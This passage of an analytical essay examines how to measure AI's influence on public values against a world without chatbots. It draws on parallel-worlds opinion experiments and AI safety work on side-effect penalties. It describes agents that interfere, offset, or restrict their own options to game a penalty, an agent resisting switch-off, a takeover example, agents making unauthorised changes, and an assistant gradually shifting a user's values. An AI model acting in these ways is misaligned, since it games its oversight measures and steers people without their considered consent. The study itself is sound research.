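where *d* is some measure of distance. The gap must stay below a limit at every step, and the gaps added together must stay within a total allowance. The reference policy may be minimal intervention, much like the inaction policy in Carroll and colleagues' model, but Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education it could be a human tutor. If a pupil's interest in history would reach 50 out of 100 without teaching, 60 with a tutor and 66 with an AI system, the system's influence is 16 points by one standard and 6 by the other.

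The formula compares averages, so it can miss polarisation. A system equally likely to move someone's attachment to privacy from 50 down to 30 or up to 70 would leave the average at 50 and appear to have no influence.

Removing the counterfactual comparison altogether creates a different problem, because we can't separate a system's effect from everyone else's without asking what would have happened in its absence. The condition on sound information compares a person's beliefs only with the evidence and with their own earlier beliefs. Suppose a user's beliefs have an error of 20 on some scale, and rumours among friends would have raised it to 40. A system that corrects some of the rumours, so that the error rises only to 25, violates the condition even though it helped. If the error would have fallen to 5 without the system but fell only to 18 with it, the system passes, although it left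 the user's beliefs less accurate than they would have been.

Ammann's warning that AI may prevent legitimate value change raises a further difficulty. An assistant that recommends hobbies based on a user's existing tastes may keep him from discovering anything new. If so, there is no change whose history anyone could examine, and the harm is that he misses out on what he might have come to value.

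Defenders of the view can reply that they don't need to avoid every counterfactual. Comparing an AI tutor with a human one takes a school term and changes little outside the classroom, and researchers can randomly assign pupils and observe both groups. None of this is true of a society that goes without AI for 14 years. The reply is convincing for single products, though someone still has to choose the reference policy. Kanwal and Tran themselves say that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where a person's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination.

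### Many endorsed steps

Comparisons over short periods can miss a large change that happens slowly. Imagine a user, Maya, whose attachment to privacy is 80 out of 100 in 2022. Her assistant asks for access to her calendar one year, her location the next and later her messages, each time explaining honestly how it will use them. Her score falls by 3 points every year, and every December she looks back on that year's change and approves of it. By 2036 her score is 38. She could have stopped at any time, and nobody deceived her, but in 2022 she would have refused a change of 42 points.

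Whether bounded influence would prevent this depends on when the comparison starts. Suppose the limit on the gap is 10 points, and Maya would have stayed at 80 without the assistant. If the comparison runs from 2022, the gap is 3, 6, 9 and then 12 points, so the assistant breaks the limit in the fourth year. If the comparison restarts each January from wherever Maya is then, the gap never exceeds 3. The yearly comparison is much easier to test, but only the long one detects the accumulated change. For a whole society, the long comparison is close to a no-AI baseline.

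Maya could instead review all 14 years at once, with her old answers and a record of each request in front of her. She would need good records, but not an imagined society without AI. If she rejects the overall change, that is strong evidence against it, even though she approved every step. Her approval would tell us less, because she would be judging by values she got from the process itself. Asking only what she would have said in 2022 has the opposite problem, because it ignores anything she has learned since. And people who grew up after 2022 could not do even this review, because they have no earlier answers to compare with their own.

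## How far long-run public values depend on chance

The range of 45 to 58 percent for acceptance of the privacy trade without chatbots is invented, and a real range could be much narrower or wider. Researchers can estimate a no-AI baseline fairly closely if a society's values end up in much the same place whatever accidents happen, but the range may be too wide to be useful if small accidents decide the outcome.

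Values can be contingent in two ways. They may depend on small accidents, such as who happens to speak first in a debate. Or they may depend on a large cause, such as a war or a new technology, and turn out much the same whenever that cause is present. Suppose we could run the years from 2022 to 2036 a hundred times without chatbots and a hundred times with them. The invented ranges below show how acceptance might vary across these runs.

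| Acceptance depends on | Runs without chatbots | Runs with chatbots | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 58–62% | 58–62% | The baseline is easy to estimate, but chatbots make no difference |
| Chatbots only | 50–54% | 58–62% | A single pair of runs reveals the effect |
| Small accidents only | 35–75% | 35–75% | Chatbots make no difference, but a single pair of runs may suggest that they do |
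| Both | 30–70% | 38–78% | The effect shows only in the average of many runs |

A baseline is most useful in the second row, where values resist accidents but respond to AI.

### Songs in parallel worlds

Researchers can run a small social process many times, which they can't do with a country's history. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts let 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a website for teenagers, listen to 48 unknown songs and download any they liked. In each of two experiments, one group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The other participants were assigned at random to one of eight "worlds", each starting with zero downloads, and also saw how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song.

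Download counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular ones less so, and the same song's success varied from world to world. Songs that did best without the counts rarely did badly with them, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of arranging them randomly in a grid. Better information about the songs or the listeners would not have removed the differences between worlds, because every world had the same songs and a similar mix of people.

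Salganik and colleagues measured a song's unpredictability as the average difference in its share of downloads between all pairs of worlds. If acceptance of the privacy trade were 45, 52 and 57 percent in three worlds without chatbots, the differences would be 7, 5 and 12 points, or 8 on average. Worlds without chatbots would then differ from each other, on average, by as much as the effect researchers were trying to measure.

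Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, instead concluded from the same data that the effects of early accidents were still fading when the experiments ended. He split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared both with how the songs ranked among people who could not see download counts. In 15 of the 16 worlds, the later half matched that ranking better.

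An early lead lasts only if later people follow it closely enough that each new group chooses the leading option at least as often as earlier groups did. Suppose 15 percent of people would choose option A on their own, but 95 percent of an unusual first group choose it. Suppose also that each later group is the same size and chooses A at a rate halfway between 15 percent and the share of all earlier people who chose it. Then 55 percent of the second group choose A. The overall share falls to 75 percent, so 45 percent of the third group choose A, and the lead keeps shrinking.

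Van de Rijt also ran an experiment long enough for choices to settle. Participants made seven two-way choices, on matters ranging from wallpaper and music to elections, after he had given the less preferred option in each an artificial lead. In every trial, the option that people preferred when choosing independently eventually won.

His argument applies where nobody punishes unpopular choices and unpopular options stay easy to find. Public values often meet neither condition, since someone with an unpopular moral view may lose friends, and others may never hear the arguments for it. It is also unclear what would correspond to the independent ranking, because people learn their values from others.

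### Parties that swap sides

Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) applied the parallel-worlds method to politics in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*. They recruited 4,581 US Democrats and Republicans for two experiments with ten worlds each, and asked for their opinions on 20 unfamiliar issues, such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies. In eight of each experiment's worlds, participants could see which party's earlier respondents were more likely to agree with a statement, and in the other two they could not.

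In the first experiment, the parties did not differ significantly on any issue in the two worlds without this information. Showing it more than doubled the average gap between them, but on 13 of the 20 issues, the party more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. The first ten people's answers predicted how the parties would divide later fairly well, with a correlation of 0.67. Opinion in the worlds without influence predicted it less well, though the paper gives that correlation as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another.

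Macy and colleagues found no sign that their worlds were converging, perhaps because participants saw which party was ahead but not by how much. In the music experiment, every download of an unpopular song raised the count shown to the next listener. In Macy's experiment, a dissenter changed what the next person saw only if the lead passed to the other party. The researchers consider showing only the leading party more realistic, because people usually know which party supports a policy but not the exact split.

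In the second experiment, participants competed for $100 by predicting which party would agree more, and then gave their own opinions. Social influence was weaker than in the first experiment. Opinion in the worlds without influence now predicted the result better (a correlation of 0.69) than the first ten answers did (0.42).

The parties can swap sides on an issue without changing overall public support. Suppose 70 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans support a proposal in one world, and the figures are reversed in another. If the parties are the same size, overall support is 55 percent in both worlds. The experiments therefore show that accidents can determine who holds an opinion, but they provide less evidence about whether accidents change how many people hold it.

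Both studies recorded what people chose in a single session, so they did not test whether an accidental lead survives years of news and argument or the arrival of a new generation. Macy and colleagues also picked issues on which few people had settled views, and they accept that religious and ideological commitments shape opinion on matters such as reproductive rights. Salganik and colleagues, however, expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where advertising and media attention add to it.

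### Abolition and economic development

History covers longer periods, but we cannot rerun it. The abolition of slavery suggests that public values were not bound to develop as they did. Slavery had lasted for thousands of years, including in rich and learned societies. The organised British campaign against the slave trade began with a committee of twelve men in 1787, four years after Britain recognised the independence of its American colonies. If Britain had kept them, its empire would have contained many more slaveholders with a reason to resist, and abolition might have come decades later or failed.

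But opposition to slavery did not depend on one committee. Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual abolition in 1780, and enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue began a successful revolt in 1791. Because these movements arose in different places, no single small accident could probably have prevented them all. They all arose during the same few decades of revolution, though, and France restored slavery in 1802 after abolishing it in 1794. This history suggests that the rejection of slavery depended more on large events than on small ones.

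Even if a change is certain to come, its timing may be uncertain, which matters because a baseline describes a particular year. Suppose acceptance of the privacy trade was certain to rise from 40 to 60 percent, at 2 points a year. If an accident delayed the start by five years, acceptance midway through the original schedule would be 40 percent instead of 50.

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel argue that as countries become richer and more secure, people care less about obedience to the group and more about individual choice and self-expression. If they are right, a forecaster who knows how rich a country will be can partly predict its values without knowing the accidents of its history.

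Between 1981 and 2022, the World Values Survey questioned 406,185 people in 76 countries that took part more than once, and 40 questions about values appeared in every round. Countries with similar incomes held similar values throughout the period, as the theory predicts, but countries' answers moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions. For example, the share of people who considered obedience an important quality in children fell from 39 to 18 percent in Australia between the first round and the last, while it rose from 32 to 49 percent in Pakistan.

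Canada and Hong Kong show how much values can differ even when incomes rise together. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person rose from about $25,000 to about $50,000 in both. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating of how justifiable homosexuality is rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada, but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong.

So wealth does not give every country the same values, but this doesn't mean that accidents decide them. In the latest rounds, neighbouring countries and countries with similar religions tended to have similar values, which suggests that these values have large and lasting causes. The countries also differ from parallel versions of one world, because they started from different positions and influence one another.

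*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* covers a different kind of value, surveying 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 unwritten rules of daily behaviour. It also finds both a common direction of change and differences between societies.

### Broad directions and single issues

Public values may be more predictable in aggregate than on any single issue, because accidents that affect individual issues partly cancel out. Similarly, nobody can forecast whether it will rain in London on a particular day ten years from now, but we can be confident that July will be warmer than January.

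Suppose accidents typically move opinion on any one issue by 8 points, and a broad measure of values averages 16 issues. If the accidents are unrelated, the average typically moves by only 8/√16 = 2 points. If opinions on any two issues tend to move together, with a correlation of *r*, the figure is

8 × √((1 + 15*r*)/16)

When *r* is 0.5, the figure is 5.8 points. A war or scandal that shifts many opinions at once can therefore make even a broad measure hard to predict.

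| Feature of public values | Evidence | How predictable it seems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight given to obedience or to individual choice | Goes with income, religion and region across 76 countries | Fairly predictable |
| Speed of change | Differed between Canada and Hong Kong despite similar growth | Less predictable |
| Which party supports a new proposal | Parties swapped sides on 13 of 20 issues | Poorly, where social influence is strong |

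Trading personal data for a service is a single issue, and each new service that requires data makes it partly unfamiliar again. An estimate that exactly 52 percent of people would have accepted this trade without chatbots is therefore much harder to defend than a claim that people in a rich country would have continued to value individual choice. But the broad claim may miss the effect that matters, since AI could change opinions about sharing data without making anyone value choice less.

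The broad dimensions may themselves depend partly on chance. Researchers construct them from opinions that tend to go together. In Macy and colleagues' first experiment, different opinions went together in different worlds. On average, the pattern in one world explained only 3 percent of the variation in another. Older groups of opinions are probably more stable, but a new controversy could join any of them.

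A climate forecast also depends on assumptions about large causes, such as the amount of greenhouse gas in the air. AI could be one of the large causes that shape values. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models people who exchange opinions through an AI system that adds a constant slant to what they say. The direction of the slant affects where collective opinion settles. Because the slant pushes every conversation the same way, its effects do not cancel out as those of unrelated accidents would.

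### Parallel worlds with AI participants

The most direct test would run many worlds with AI participants and many without. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) recommends comparing human-only, AI-only and mixed groups while holding other conditions fixed. In a study of values, the number of worlds matters as much as the number of people. If worlds of the same kind typically differ from their average by 6 points, the difference between one world with AI and one without has a typical error of 6 × √2, or about 8.5 points, which is more than the 8-point effect in the privacy example. With 18 worlds of each kind, the error falls to 2 points.

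In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) made the comparison on a small scale. They placed participants on a 25-position grid and asked them whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease. Over eight rounds, participants read their neighbours' statements, picked the one the group would most likely agree with, and reworded it. The researchers scored each statement as −1, 0 or 1 and measured polarisation as the variance of the scores. The variance ended at 0.45 among humans, 0.20 in a network that was half human and half Grok (xAI's model), and an average of 0.36 among copies of Grok alone.

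The mixed network was the least divided, but the researchers ran it and the human network only once each. They ran the Grok network 21 times, and their reported uncertainty implies that single runs typically differed from the average by about 0.3. If human networks vary as much, chance could easily explain the 0.25 gap between the human and mixed networks. Participants were also judging what a group would say about a factual question, rather than expressing their own values.

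*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated the music experiment on a much larger scale, replacing people with 168,480 AI agents based on 13 language models. Each model had one independent world and 16 in which agents could see earlier recommendations. Each agent chose four of 48 newly generated songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend.

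Results in the AI worlds were generally further from independent judgement than those in the human worlds. Models that do not reason step by step before answering were more than twice as unpredictable as humans, but three of the five reasoning models were slightly more predictable than humans when the list was in order of popularity. The AI worlds also lacked the steady self-correction of the human ones. When the list was in order of popularity, their later recommendations were on average hardly closer to the independent ranking than earlier ones.

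Hashemi and colleagues caution that their agents read lyrics while the humans had heard music, so the comparison needs a matched human experiment. None of their worlds mixed humans and AI. But if AI participants make public opinion more sensitive to chance events, the world with AI may be harder to predict than the world without it. An observed 60 percent could then be an unusual result even for a society with chatbots, and the difference between it and an accurate baseline would be a poor measure of chatbots' usual effect.

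Longer experiments could replace participants gradually, as societies do. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) describes a design in which each generation learns a problem-solving task from the one before, and some lines of learners include AI players at the start. Researchers could use the same design with moral opinions to test whether a shift caused by AI lasts after everyone who met the AI has left.

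An easier test would use existing surveys. Forecasters could use each country's answers up to 2000 to predict its answers in 2020, then compare their errors on broad dimensions with their errors on single issues. The errors would reflect the forecasters' ignorance as well as chance, but they would replace the invented range of 45 to 58 percent with one based on actual forecasts.

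## When the comparison with AI's absence should begin

Chance events can change opinion a lot over 14 years but less over one, which is a reason to prefer a shorter comparison. Each year, researchers could ask what would follow if AI did nothing from then on, instead of asking what people would value in 2036 if no company had released a chatbot in 2022.

AI safety researchers have studied this choice in small simulated worlds as part of their work on side effects, which are unintended changes that an AI system makes while carrying out a task. For example, a robot told only to carry a box across a room may break a vase on the way.

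### A penalty for changing the world

Nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore study a general penalty. At each step, the agent (the AI system in the model) receives

task reward − β × *d*(current state, baseline state)

where *d* measures the distance between two states of the world and the weight β sets how much that distance matters. With a suitable weight, an agent that could save a little time by walking into a vase goes around it. An agent that has to make an omelette still breaks the eggs, because the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty.

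One of their distance measures, relative reachability, is based on what the agent can still bring about. Let *R*(*x*, *s*) be close to 1 if the agent can get from state *x* to state *s* quickly, and 0 if it can't get there at all. With *N* possible states, the distance is

*d* = (1/*N*) × Σ max(*R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(current, *s*), 0)

summed over every state *s*. Breaking a hundred vases puts more states out of reach than breaking one, so it costs more.

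The baseline can be the starting state, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start, or the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing only at its last step. Each baseline has an equivalent for public values. The figures below continue the privacy example.

| Baseline | Equivalent in 2036 | Acceptance | Apparent effect of AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | The values people held in 2022 | 40% | 20 points |
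| Inaction since the start | The values people would hold if there had been no public chatbots since 2022 | 52% | 8 points |
| Stepwise inaction | The values people would hold if chatbots had gone silent at the end of 2035 | 59% | 1 point |

### The sushi, the vase and the open door

Krakovna and colleagues test the starting-state baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent's only task is to reach a goal square, which it can do just as quickly without touching the dish. But once the person has eaten the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state. The agent would be penalized for this, so it takes the sushi off the belt, which the researchers call interference.

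A system penalized for every departure from the values of 2022 would have a similar reason to block changes it did not cause. Acceptance of the privacy trade would have risen to 52 percent without chatbots, but the system would try to hold it at 40. It would also resist growing public support for a reform, such as votes for prisoners.

Comparing with inaction since the start removes this problem, because the person eats the sushi in the baseline as well. But it creates a different problem, which the vase test shows. A vase is moving along a belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so a rescued vase is a lasting departure from it. Suppose the agent loses 2 points for each step the difference lasts. If it keeps the vase safe for 18 more steps, it loses 36 points and is left with 14. If it puts the vase back at once and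 the difference lasts only 3 steps, it keeps 44. The agent therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back to break, which researchers call offsetting.

The equivalent for public values would be to reverse welcome changes. Suppose chatbots had made people less prejudiced against mental illness than they would otherwise have been. A system with this penalty would have a reason to bring the prejudice back. In their review *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) warn that reversing old changes can do severe harm, because people may have made decisions that depend on those changes. Someone who told an employer about past depression, expecting understanding, would suffer if the prejudice returned. Waldron's argument about changed circumstances also applies here.

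Stepwise inaction penalizes each change once, when the agent makes it, so the agent gains nothing by putting the vase back. But in its simplest form, this baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase would still break if the agent did nothing on the step when it lands, so the baseline doesn't count the breakage. Researchers therefore add "inaction rollouts", which simulate the agent doing nothing further, with and without its latest action, and compare the results.

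Even with rollouts, an agent may have no incentive to prevent damage it has set in motion. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to go to the store. It opens the front door to leave, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent is penalized for the future breakage when it opens the door. From then on, the vase breaks by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door behind it.

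Driving can create the same problem. A car has to accelerate to get anywhere, and once it is moving, doing nothing may carry it through a red light and into a pedestrian. The agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates. After that, hitting the pedestrian adds no further penalty, and braking may add one because it departs from the default.

If the comparison restarts each year, AI's influence on public values in one year becomes part of the next year's norm. Maya's assistant took advantage of this when it changed her attachment to privacy by only 3 points a year.

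### What the simulations found

Krakovna and colleagues scored their agents from 0 (undesired behaviour) to 1 (desired behaviour) and averaged the scores over 20 runs. The table gives the results for a version of relative reachability that counts both reversible and irreversible changes. In the box test, the agent has to avoid pushing a box into a corner that it can't get the box out of.

| Test | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction since the start | Stepwise inaction |
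| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | High | High |
| Vase | 0.98 | High | 0 | High |
| Box | 0 | High | High | High |

In two of the three tests, a badly chosen baseline did more harm than having no penalty. In the vase test, agents penalized only for irreversible losses also avoided offsetting, because they could always put the vase back, so removing it incurred no penalty.

Stepwise inaction did well in every test, but none of the tests included the open-door case. The researchers also gave the agents a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing. Nobody has such a model of a society. The results show what incentives a baseline creates once someone knows it, but not how to find it.

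Stepwise inaction is still used. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses this baseline because it doesn't penalize a single action more than once and doesn't penalize inaction.

### Delayed effects or reversals

Restarting the comparison at every step prevents offsetting, but it also removes the agent's reason to close the door. Comparing with inaction since the start restores that reason, but it also gives the agent a reason to put the vase back on the belt. A designer who wants to catch delayed effects therefore has to allow some offsetting.

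In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues recommend using a default in which the agent has done nothing since the start. By their definition, the agent has a reason to interfere if some course of action earns more than this default once the task reward is removed. They prove that their method creates no such reason in worlds without chance, and discuss worlds with chance separately.

Whether an agent should undo an effect depends on whether the effect was part of the task's purpose or only a means to it. The agent should close a door it opened to get to the store, but it should not break a vase it was asked to protect. One solution is to keep rewarding the agent while the vase is safe, so that it would lose more reward by breaking the vase than it would gain by avoiding the penalty. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side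 Effects*, object that a reward large enough to prevent this offsetting may also outweigh the penalty for real harm. Many tasks also have no clear moment of completion, and an agent that keeps receiving reward has a reason to resist being switched off.

Another solution is to restart the comparison only when the agent completes part of its task. A society could similarly restart it whenever the public deliberately approved a change, perhaps in a referendum. Approved changes would then be safe from reversal, while influence that nobody had considered would still count. But AI might have influenced the referendum too, and restarting would then permanently hide that influence.

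Adding up the yearly effects does not solve the problem, because earlier effects can fade. Suppose acceptance would stay at 52 percent without chatbots, and half of any gap from that level closes each year. If chatbots add 4 points every year, the gap grows from 4 points to 6 to 7 and settles near 8. The yearly effects add up to 56 points over 14 years, seven times the real difference.

Yearly comparisons can also understate AI's effect. Suppose chatbots add one point in 2023 and then stop influencing opinion, but word of mouth enlarges the gap by a fifth each year. By 2036 the gap is 1.2¹³, or about 10.7 points, although the yearly comparisons total only 1. A perfect rollout in 2023 would have predicted the other 9.7 points, but no later comparison would have detected them.

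Yearly comparisons can detect a sudden change, but small yearly effects can add up to a large total. To measure influence that builds up over many years, the comparison has to start before AI was widely used.

### Changing what would happen by default

One contributor to an AI safety forum found that an agent may accept a penalty to restrict its own future choices. In the example, a robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button and incurs a penalty whenever its ability to reach a red button changes. The direct route to the blue button also brings the robot closer to the red one, so each step incurs a penalty. But if the robot first blocks itself from moving south toward the red button for a long time, it incurs one penalty and can then walk to the blue button without any more.

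The robot was never going to press the red button, and it gives up the option only because the penalty depends on what it *could* do. Such an agent is time-inconsistent, meaning it will accept a loss now to limit its later choices. The same problem can arise with all three baselines. The contributor attributed it to distance measures that depend on the agent's best available actions, rather than to restarting the comparison.

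A penalty based on surveys of public values would not depend on an agent's options in this way. But a company could still change what would happen if its assistant did nothing this year. If it persuades schools to print the assistant's lessons in their textbooks, pupils will keep learning those lessons even if the assistant is switched off, so the company's measured influence will fall.

### When every action changes everything

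All of this assumes that a small action leaves the world close to the baseline. Lindner and colleagues argue that in a chaotic system, where tiny differences grow until they affect almost everything, any action leads to a state very different from the one inaction would have produced. Harmless and harmful actions then both receive a large penalty.

Suppose that a harmless way of doing a task moves the world 100 units from the baseline and earns 50 points, while a harmful shortcut moves it 103 units and earns 52. The agent will do the task the harmless way only if the 50 points exceed the penalty, which requires a penalty weight below 0.5. It will prefer the harmless way to the shortcut only if the weight is above 2/3. No weight meets both conditions, so the agent either does nothing or takes the shortcut.

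Lindner and colleagues argue for this but don't test it with an experiment, and they limit the argument to environments where ordinary actions, such as moving about, have chaotic effects. If only unusual actions have such effects, the agent can avoid those actions and still work. The problem gets worse as agents get better at prediction, because an agent counts only the chaotic effects it can foresee.

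Penalties can stop agents from acting even without chaos. *RLVP* (2026) uses a different kind of penalty, for breaking rules that a program can check. When the researchers trained agents on the penalty alone, with no reward for completing the task, success fell to zero in every run.

The listeners who chose songs in parallel worlds produced different hits without AI. If public opinion is also sensitive to accidents, a large difference between the real 2036 and a world without chatbots would not show that chatbots did anything objectionable.

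Game designers can deal with chaos by comparing many states instead of two. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a test built on Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. On some boards, random growth means there is no single state the board would have reached without the agent. The researchers therefore run the board for 1,000 steps after the agent finishes, do the same with an untouched copy, and compare the average patterns. Even two untouched boards differ by roughly 10 percent of the average number of randomly changing cells.

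This works because the boards soon settle down or keep producing the same kinds of patterns, so one long history shows most of what could have happened. Societies don't repeat themselves like this, so watching one country for another thousand years would not show what its people might have thought in 2036.

### Ignoring the small differences

Another remedy is to measure only large-scale features of the world. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, suggest choosing millions or billions of these, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange and the brightness of the South Pole at night. The positions of individual atoms no longer matter, but an AI that took over the world would almost certainly disturb some of the features. The penalty is the largest value of

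|*P*(features | AI switched on) − *P*(features | AI never switched on)|

over all possible combinations of features.

Using probabilities matters as much as choosing the right features. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits and votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The winner of an election is a large-scale feature, so ignoring small details does not remove this effect. But if nobody could have predicted which candidate the apricots would help, Alice's odds of winning were about the same with either breakfast, so the AI had little impact in the sense that matters. Lindner and colleagues also recommend comparing probabilities, averaged over every outside disturbance, though they knew of no penalty that did so. Natural reward evolution, the baseline in Carroll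 and colleagues' definition of influence, is a probability distribution of this kind.

Lindner and colleagues point out two limits of large-scale features. Chaos can affect them too, as it does the weather, and an advanced AI might replace the features its designers chose with more detailed ones.

Naiff and Goel describe a deeper problem, using an example from Armstrong. An AI realises that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing everyone would be trivial by comparison if measured by the mass displaced. The features therefore have to be chosen to reflect what people care about, not by size alone.

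A no-AI baseline could likewise use broad measures, such as the average of many opinions, because accidents change an average less than they change a single opinion. But someone has to decide which measures matter, and asking the public in 2036 would bring back the original problem, because AI may have influenced its answer.

### A society cannot do nothing

Doing nothing can be a strange standard even in a simulation, where the agent has an action that amounts to being switched off for a step. Wainwright and Eckersley note that an agent driving a car might conclude that taking its hands off the wheel is the least disruptive choice. Krakovna and colleagues add that on a winding road, doing nothing always leads to a crash, so the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Following the road might be a better default, but that rule only works for driving.

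A country that depended on AI in 2036 would be in a similar position. If every chatbot went silent for a year, clinics and schools would have to improvise, and people's opinions would partly reflect the disruption. Those opinions would be poor evidence about a society that had never had chatbots. Other defaults are possible, but they measure different things.

| What "doing nothing" for a year could mean | What the comparison would measure |
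| --- | --- |
| Every chatbot goes silent | AI's influence mixed with the effects of an outage |
| Companies release no new models | The influence of that year's releases only |
| People take over the chatbots' work | The difference between advice from AI and advice from people |

The last row resembles a proposal that *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) attributes to Kosoy, in which the baseline is an agent that always hands the decision to a human.

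Starting the comparison in 2022 avoids the outage, but it requires a reason why chatbots did not appear. Armstrong and Levinstein can build such a reason into their design. The signal that switches on their AI passes through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, so the AI could really fail to come on, and the cause would be known. But they admit that the AI's builders would probably try again, as companies would have done after 2022.

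A society also contains many AI systems, and Armstrong and Levinstein warn that systems with a low impact individually could have a large impact together. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) divides a joint penalty among agents by calculating how much each could have reduced it while the others behaved as before. This method would not help with the two companies whose assistants could each raise acceptance by 8 points alone, because neither company could have reduced the effect by itself.

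Some recent tests of AI agents check whether the user authorised each action instead of using the inaction baseline. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2 percent of the 2,211 runs, the agent did something unauthorised, such as contacting the wrong person. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8 percent included an unauthorised change.

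A similar test would ask whether people had agreed to the influence on their values, which requires no imagined society or starting date. An assistant that secretly steers its users would fail this test, but Maya's would pass because she agreed to every request.

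## Whether the comparison still concerns the same people

A comparison that starts in 2022 can detect influence that builds up slowly, but the longer it runs, the fewer people the two societies have in common. This hardly matters for the 2036 survey, because everyone old enough to answer it was alive in 2022. Apart from some deaths and migration, the world without chatbots has the same adults. Maya can ask what she would have thought without her assistant, but her great-grandchildren can't ask this about themselves because they would probably never have existed in a world without chatbots.

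Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argues that if your parents had not conceived you within a month of when they did, you would never have existed. A different egg and sperm would have produced a sibling instead. He chooses a month to keep the claim uncontroversial, since even a few seconds' delay would almost certainly have let a different sperm reach the same egg, but he thinks it may then be indeterminate whether the child would have been you. Parfit thinks his claim holds even if Kant was whoever wrote the *Critique of Pure Reason*, so that another couple's child could have been Kant, because no other child would in fact have written it.

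Anything that alters daily life on a large scale alters who is born, because people meet different partners or conceive at different times. Parfit compares the effect to ripples spreading in a pool. He asks how many of us could claim we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. By that reasoning, Fogel's America without railroads would have contained many people by 1890 who were never born in the real one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* gives a smaller example, a European Commission finding that the Erasmus student exchange programme may have led to more than a million babies.

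### How fast the public changes

Suppose a country has equal numbers of adults at every age from 18 to 80, a span of 62 years. The first people born after a divergence in 2022 turn 18 in 2040. From then until 2102, their share of all adults in year *Y* is

(*Y* − 2040) / 62

| Year | Adults born after the divergence | Adults with no counterpart, if the overlap fades over 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
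| 2036 | 0% | 0% |
| 2050 | 16% | 4% |
| 2060 | 32% | 16% |
| 2080 | 65% | 48% |
| 2102 | 100% | 84% |

The middle column is an upper limit on how many adults have no counterpart in the world without chatbots, because some couples would have conceived the same child in both worlds. Parfit expects this overlap to shrink gradually. In his example of a choice between two economic policies, he allows three centuries before the two possible populations have no one in common. In the last column, the share of newborns who would have existed anyway falls steadily from 100 percent in 2022 to zero in 2042, on the assumption that chatbots change daily life faster than those policies would.

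The problem arises sooner if the histories diverge earlier. If the imagined history had split from ours in 1990, before most uses of machine learning, up to 45 percent of adults in 2036 would have no counterpart in it.

### What the gap could still show

Suppose acceptance of the privacy trade is 60 percent in 2102 and would have been 52 percent without chatbots. Someone could cite this gap to argue that the distribution of values differs between the two societies, that AI made particular people worse off, or that AI displaced values with a better claim to authority.

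The claim about the distribution still holds even if the two publics have no members in common. We can compare their percentages, just as we can compare the average height of adults in 1900 and today. But the gap between the percentages no longer implies that AI changed anyone's mind. Parfit observes that a general can always be on the winning side, either by winning battles or by changing sides when he is about to lose. Acceptance can likewise rise because people are persuaded or because the public consists of different people.

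For example, suppose 70 percent of people from urban families and 40 percent of people from rural families accept the trade in both worlds. If 40 percent of the public comes from urban families in the world without chatbots, overall acceptance there is 52 percent. If chatbots lead rural families to have fewer children, so that two-thirds of the public comes from urban families, acceptance is 60 percent. Chatbots have then caused the entire eight-point gap by changing the mix of families people come from, without persuading anyone.

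The claim about harm is harder to defend. Take Rosa, born in 2050, who cares little about privacy because she grew up with chatbots. Suppose this is a real loss for her. Without chatbots, she would not have existed, so she could not have cared more about privacy. If her life is worth living, chatbots have not made her worse off. Some people think that causing someone to exist can benefit them, and on that view chatbots benefited Rosa. Parfit calls the difficulty of explaining what is wrong with such choices the non-identity problem. The claim about harm could still be true of people who would have existed anyway, who make up at least 68 percent of adults in 2060 but perhaps none in 2102.

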